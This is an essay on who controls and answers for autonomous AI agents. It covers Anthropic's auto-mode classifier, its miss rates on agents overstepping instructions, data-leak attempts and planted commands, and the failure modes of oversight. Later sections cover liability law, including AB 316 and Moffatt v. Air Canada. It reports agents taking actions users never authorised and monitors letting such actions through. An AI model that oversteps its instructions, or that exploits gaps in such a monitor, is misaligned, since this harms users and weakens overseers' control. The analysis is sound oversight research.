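The vehicle rules are good evidence that lawmakers will accept machines that nobody is watching, but weaker evidence that the same approach will work for AI agents. A car can usually pull over, roads have detailed traffic rules, and a public authority approves the system before anyone uses it. No public authority tests purchasing agents, and stopping one does not reverse a payment it has already made.

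### A classifier in place of the approver

Limits set in advance also need something to enforce them as fast as the agent acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second AI model takes over the human's job of approving actions in that mode. Harmless actions such as reading a file go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project's own folder. The second model, a classifier, allows or blocks the rest.

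The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the human to step in, or ends the session if it has no way to ask. This is an escalation trigger of the kind Baum and colleagues describe.

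Anthropic has published several error rates, the last two of them in its August announcement.

| What the classifier judged | Its errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from ordinary work by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Allowed 11% |
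| Artificial attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research | Allowed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

The 17 per cent figure comes closest to what worries most users, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

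The 11 per cent figure comes from the experiment in which only 143 of 1,053 testers refused a planted command. The researchers changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran. The classifier judged the same commands. It blocked 937 and would have let the other 116 (11 per cent) through.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, drew attention to those 116 in August 2026. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more confirmation from outside Anthropic. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

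The experiment shows that the classifier beats people who click through prompts, but it doesn't show that the classifier beats a careful expert. Anthropic concedes that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or habits. In addition, another AI model graded the harm.

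### Does control pass through the overseer?

A company can control an agent through an automated overseer only if it controls what the overseer does. With auto mode, the user and Anthropic share that control. Anthropic writes the fixed instructions, which determine how the classifier interprets an action and what counts as the user's consent. Users can change which systems the classifier trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes. People who never open those settings rely on Anthropic's view of what they would want, which may be sensible but does not put them in control.

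Anthropic also decided how much risk to accept on its users' behalf, though a bank, for example, might have preferred more interruptions and fewer missed oversteps. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6 per cent of real oversteps but would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

Organisations can take back some of this power by adding rules that the classifier must enforce even when a user asks for an exception. If the purchasing company banned advance payments this way, the classifier would stop the agent from making one even if a hurried employee asked for it. Someone would have to switch auto mode off or make the payment by hand.

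An overseer can also lose track of what a human authorised when one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives its task as though a user had written it, so an overseer that watches only that agent will treat everything as authorised by a human. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still distinguish what the user requested from what the agent came up with itself.

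A second requirement is that people find out about the overseer's errors. They soon notice false alarms, which interrupt their work, but nobody notices a harmful action the overseer allowed until the damage appears. Complaints will therefore tend to push designers to make the overseer more permissive, unless somebody also checks what it allows.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the purchasing agent's actions is harmful and an overseer matches the error rates of 0.4 per cent for harmless actions and 17 per cent for harmful ones, although nobody has measured such rates for purchasing. In an average hour, the overseer would block about three of the agent's 600 actions, most of them harmless. It would let a harmful action through about once every ten hours. The supervisor could review all three blocked actions and use the other 117 of the hour's 120 checks on a random sample of the allowed actions. That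 sample would include a missed harmful action only about once every 50 hours. These checks would catch too few harmful actions to prevent most losses, but over several months they would show roughly how often the overseer misses harmful actions, provided that the supervisor recognised them.

Two checks are much better than one only if they miss different things. Anthropic's experiment suggests that people and the classifier often miss the same things. Of the 143 commands that testers refused, the classifier had blocked 137. Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5 per cent (6 of 116) of those it allowed, probably because some commands looked less alarming to everyone. Adding the testers' review of every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A second classifier built on the same model might share even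 more of the first one's mistakes, whereas a spending limit at the bank does not depend on anyone's judgement of a command.

An overseer that judged orders one at a time would probably not have caught the fault in the invented case, since each order may have looked sound. A trigger based on the running total could have caught it. Suppose the agent normally spent £500 a minute and the fault raised this to £600. A rule to pause the agent at £500 over the expected total would have stopped it at 10:05, after 50 faulty actions, with nobody watching. The company would have been controlling its agent through a decision it had made earlier, as long as the agent could not alter the rule. But spending varies on ordinary mornings, and a manager tired of false alarms might have set the margin at £1,500. The agent would then have stopped at 10:15, no sooner than it did under the supervisor.

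## Is someone in control if they are liable but cannot intervene?

If a manager sets an agent's spending rule too loosely, the company may have to pay for harm that nobody there could have stopped in time. Some people would still say the company controls the agent, because it chose to run the risk and profits when things go well. Others reply that these facts only determine who pays. They think the company was not in control if it could do nothing while the harm was happening.

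French custody law partly supports each side. In Franck, losing control of a car freed its owner from liability, but the owner of an animal that strays remains liable. The rule on animals shows that legislators can hold people liable without claiming that they were in control.

### Precautions before the agent starts

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) examines the incentives that different liability rules create. If the law does nothing, losses stay with whoever suffers them. That gives potential victims a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help a cyclist hit by a self-driving car or a patient whose scan an AI agent misread. They may not even know that AI was involved. Only the developer and the deployer can reduce the risk, and they can do much of this before the agent starts.

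To compare how two rules would affect the purchasing company, suppose the agent's faults cost outsiders £60 an hour on average. A spending cap would cost the company £5 an hour and prevent £20 of that harm. Four more supervisors, enough to check every action, would cost £100 an hour and prevent the remaining £40.

Under a negligence rule, the company generally has to take only precautions that cost less than the harm they are likely to prevent. It must adopt the cap but need not hire the supervisors, and it owes nothing for the remaining £40. Under strict liability, it would still adopt the cap and not hire the supervisors, but it would have to pay the £40. If the agent saves the company £30 an hour after the cost of the cap, running it is worthwhile under negligence but not under strict liability.

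Neither rule gives the company a reason to pay for anyone who could intervene. Liability can lead a company to make an agent safer, or to keep it switched off, without giving people any more power over the agent while it runs.

### California's AB 316

Victims also need a defendant who can pay, and they might have none if a company could blame its agent.

California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

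*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Jones Walker, calls the statute narrow and notes that it does not create strict liability. Someone suing the purchasing company for negligence would still have to prove that the company had been careless. The company could defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent and capped what the agent could spend.

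The law may have changed little in practice. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the California Senate Rules Committee said it knew of no case in which this defence had succeeded. Business groups worried less about losing the defence than about courts reading the bill to exclude all evidence of how an AI system behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it did not affect.

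### Air Canada's chatbot

The Senate analysis gives one example, from Canada, of a company trying the defence. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot's answer was that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that contradicted this, and the airline refused a refund.

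In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

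The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, so this was not strict liability. But it did not name any precaution the airline had neglected, and Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision therefore does not settle whether a company is liable when it tests a system thoroughly and the system still goes wrong. The tribunal also did not ask whether anyone could have corrected the chatbot during the conversation.

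The law professor Steve Hedley described *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially" (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The decision is good evidence that companies will struggle to deny responsibility for their chatbots, but it is little help in deciding who controls an autonomous agent.

### Is existing law enough?

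Another analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), warned that AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee. Courts might then struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. Herbosch replies that only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. This answer works for the purchasing agent, since anyone could have predicted that it might buy too much, even if not that it would order exactly 400 valves.

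Herbosch concludes that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, needs refining but not replacing, though the refinements he proposes are substantial. He would make developers strictly liable for harm their agents cause, except when the harm results from a deployer's informed choice or the agent greatly benefits people who don't pay for it. Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, but the law would demand more care from those who knew more about the system. For a simple system that the deployer understood well, this would come close to strict liability.

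Current US law does not go that far. Courts usually treat a bad output as a design defect and ask whether the design was reasonable. Product liability also excludes purely financial losses, which are the most likely kind in the purchasing case. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which liability is strict.

Herbosch also sees a drawback in making developers pay for all the harm their systems cause. If self-driving cars prevent accidents, many of the people who benefit will not have bought one. A developer that pays for every crash but earns nothing from the crashes it prevents may invest too little. For such systems, he would spread some of the cost across society through compulsory insurance or subsidies.

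Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes applying strict liability to all AI harms. He argues that a treadmill that uses AI is much less dangerous than a demolition robot that uses it, that negligence law has adapted to new technologies before, and that no current theory of tort justifies a separate system for AI. The treadmill example is a good reason not to have a single rule, but a weaker objection to strict liability for agents whose actions nobody can follow, because a negligence rule may not require a company to pay for supervision that costs more than the harm it would prevent.

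Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, would protect end users from negligence claims unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. He imagines an elderly blogger who publishes a scandalous story without realising that an AI system made it up. Making the blogger pay does seem harsh. The argument is less convincing for a company that chose an agent to save money and decides what the agent may buy.

### Blaming the nearest human

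Even if a company is legally liable, people may blame an employee. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

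One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had switched off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged that night. The operators did make the accident worse, but the coverage exaggerated their part in it.

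After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the company settled with her family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a kind of monitoring task that people do badly.

Liability rules can encourage this pattern. Herbosch warns against letting a deployer's carelessness excuse the developer, because developers might then design systems to highlight that carelessness instead of preventing harm. For example, an agent that asked for approval 600 times an hour would produce a thorough record of human decisions but leave the person only six seconds to make each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns organisations not to add a human to a process to deflect accountability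 for the system's decisions.

### Four conditions of effective control

A court could avoid blaming the wrong person by asking what power that person actually had. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spanish and French law, proposes four conditions for effective human control, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). The person must have access to the relevant information, understand how the system works, have a real chance to contradict it, and have effective power to intervene. A court should also ask whether the person used that power. Good records help prove these points but do not give anyone control.

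Researchers who studied AI agents in a computational biology laboratory arrived at a similar list. According to the Social Science Research Council, their four components of effective oversight are knowing the system, sufficiently observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time.

Under Silva Urdaneta's conditions, the purchasing supervisor had little effective control at 10:05. They had a stop button and may have understood the agent, but they lacked information that would have revealed the fault, such as a running total of spending.

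This does not automatically make the company or the developer liable. Silva Urdaneta proposes that courts identify who controlled the relevant technical, organisational and decision-making conditions, and then ask whether the poor oversight caused the harm. Suppose a supplier lost £10,000, and a chart of total spending would have given the supervisor a 40 per cent chance of catching the fault in time. The supplier could not prove that the missing chart had probably caused the loss, but a court could still award £4,000 under the doctrine of loss of chance. Herbosch notes that American courts apply such doctrines mainly to medical malpractice.

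Elish's objection applies much more strongly to the supervisor than to the company, which set the agent's speed and the supervisor's workload. But a small firm can be in a position like the supervisor's. If it can only accept or refuse a large developer's product and cannot examine how the model works, strict liability for deployers could make it pay for the developer's mistakes.

### Owing an explanation without being at fault

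The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that someone who could not have prevented a harm can still owe its victims more than money, though critics of liability without power may assume otherwise. In a case he borrows from Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

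In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener calls what the driver owes them *strict moral answerability*. People must answer for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they fully met that obligation. The driver should explain what happened and what care he took, though a short answer may be enough. In Kiener's view, proof of care can clear him of blame but he still has to answer, whereas under strict liability it would not affect whether he had to pay.

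Some philosophers reject this view. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument, but thinks his view best explains why it would be wrong for the driver to walk away.

Kiener extends the idea to AI with the example of a self-driving car. Carol's software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because both things happen at once. Neither is at fault, but both must answer for the crash. Kiener therefore expects AI to leave many people responsible, while others fear a responsibility gap, in which nobody is. The practical risk is that each person will leave the explaining to somebody else.

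Kiener gives a good reason to think that people who could not have prevented a harm can owe more than money. He does not show that they were in control, and his argument does not require it, since it applies to the lorry driver, who could not have saved the child.

### Prevention, explanation and payment

People who argue about whether a liable person is "in control" often treat three separate questions as one: who could have prevented the harm, who must explain it, and who must pay for it. The table gives the answers for the invented case, assuming that the faulty orders also harmed an outside supplier.

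| | Could they have prevented the harm? | What must they explain? | Must they pay the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Hardly any of it, since each order may have looked sound | What they checked and when they ordered the stop | Usually not, because employers pay for their employees' mistakes |
| Deployer (the company) | Much of it, by limiting total spending, delaying payments or arranging a faster stop | Why it let the agent act five times faster than anyone could check | Yes if it was careless; under strict liability, even if it was careful |
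| Developer | Perhaps, if the fault was in the model and testing could have revealed it | How the model can fail and what it told the company | Under Herbosch's proposal, yes, unless the company made an informed choice to take the risk; under US product liability, not for purely financial loss |

The company could have prevented much of the harm, but mostly before 10:00. It controlled whether to run the agent and on what terms, and it can change those terms tomorrow. Calling the company the controller is accurate in that sense, but misleading if it means the company could have corrected the orders at 10:05. A supervisor who took the job as it was, and could not change the agent's speed or limits, lacked even that earlier control.

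The developer's liability is the least settled. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees remaining gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. The company might also be able to recover its own lost payments from the developer, perhaps under their contract.

### Does liability change how companies use agents?

The argument that liability moves precautions to the time of deployment is a prediction about behaviour. The Senate analysis predicts that AB 316 will encourage careful vetting of AI products before anyone uses them, but it contains no data. The law is also a poor test of the prediction. If companies behaved exactly as before, it might be because the excuse the law abolished had never worked.

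A better test would compare two similar places, one of which made companies strictly liable for harm by agents that can spend money. Researchers would record what companies did before and after the change:

- how many set limits on total spending or delayed large payments;
- how long a stop took in unannounced drills;
- how many harmful actions agents took per 1,000, according to banks, customers or insurers;
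- whether companies stopped using agents for work that saved them little.

A fall in low-value uses would be especially informative, because strict liability should cause it but negligence liability usually should not. Insurance premiums would also be worth checking, because if companies pay the same premium with or without a spending cap, they have much less reason to adopt one.

More paperwork would be weak evidence. Lee and colleagues already advise companies to keep records of permissions, tests and approvals, which could help them in court even if their agents became no safer. Companies might also respond by requiring supervisors to approve more actions. If the purchasing supervisor had to approve all 600 actions an hour, they would have six seconds for each, but checking one properly takes 30.
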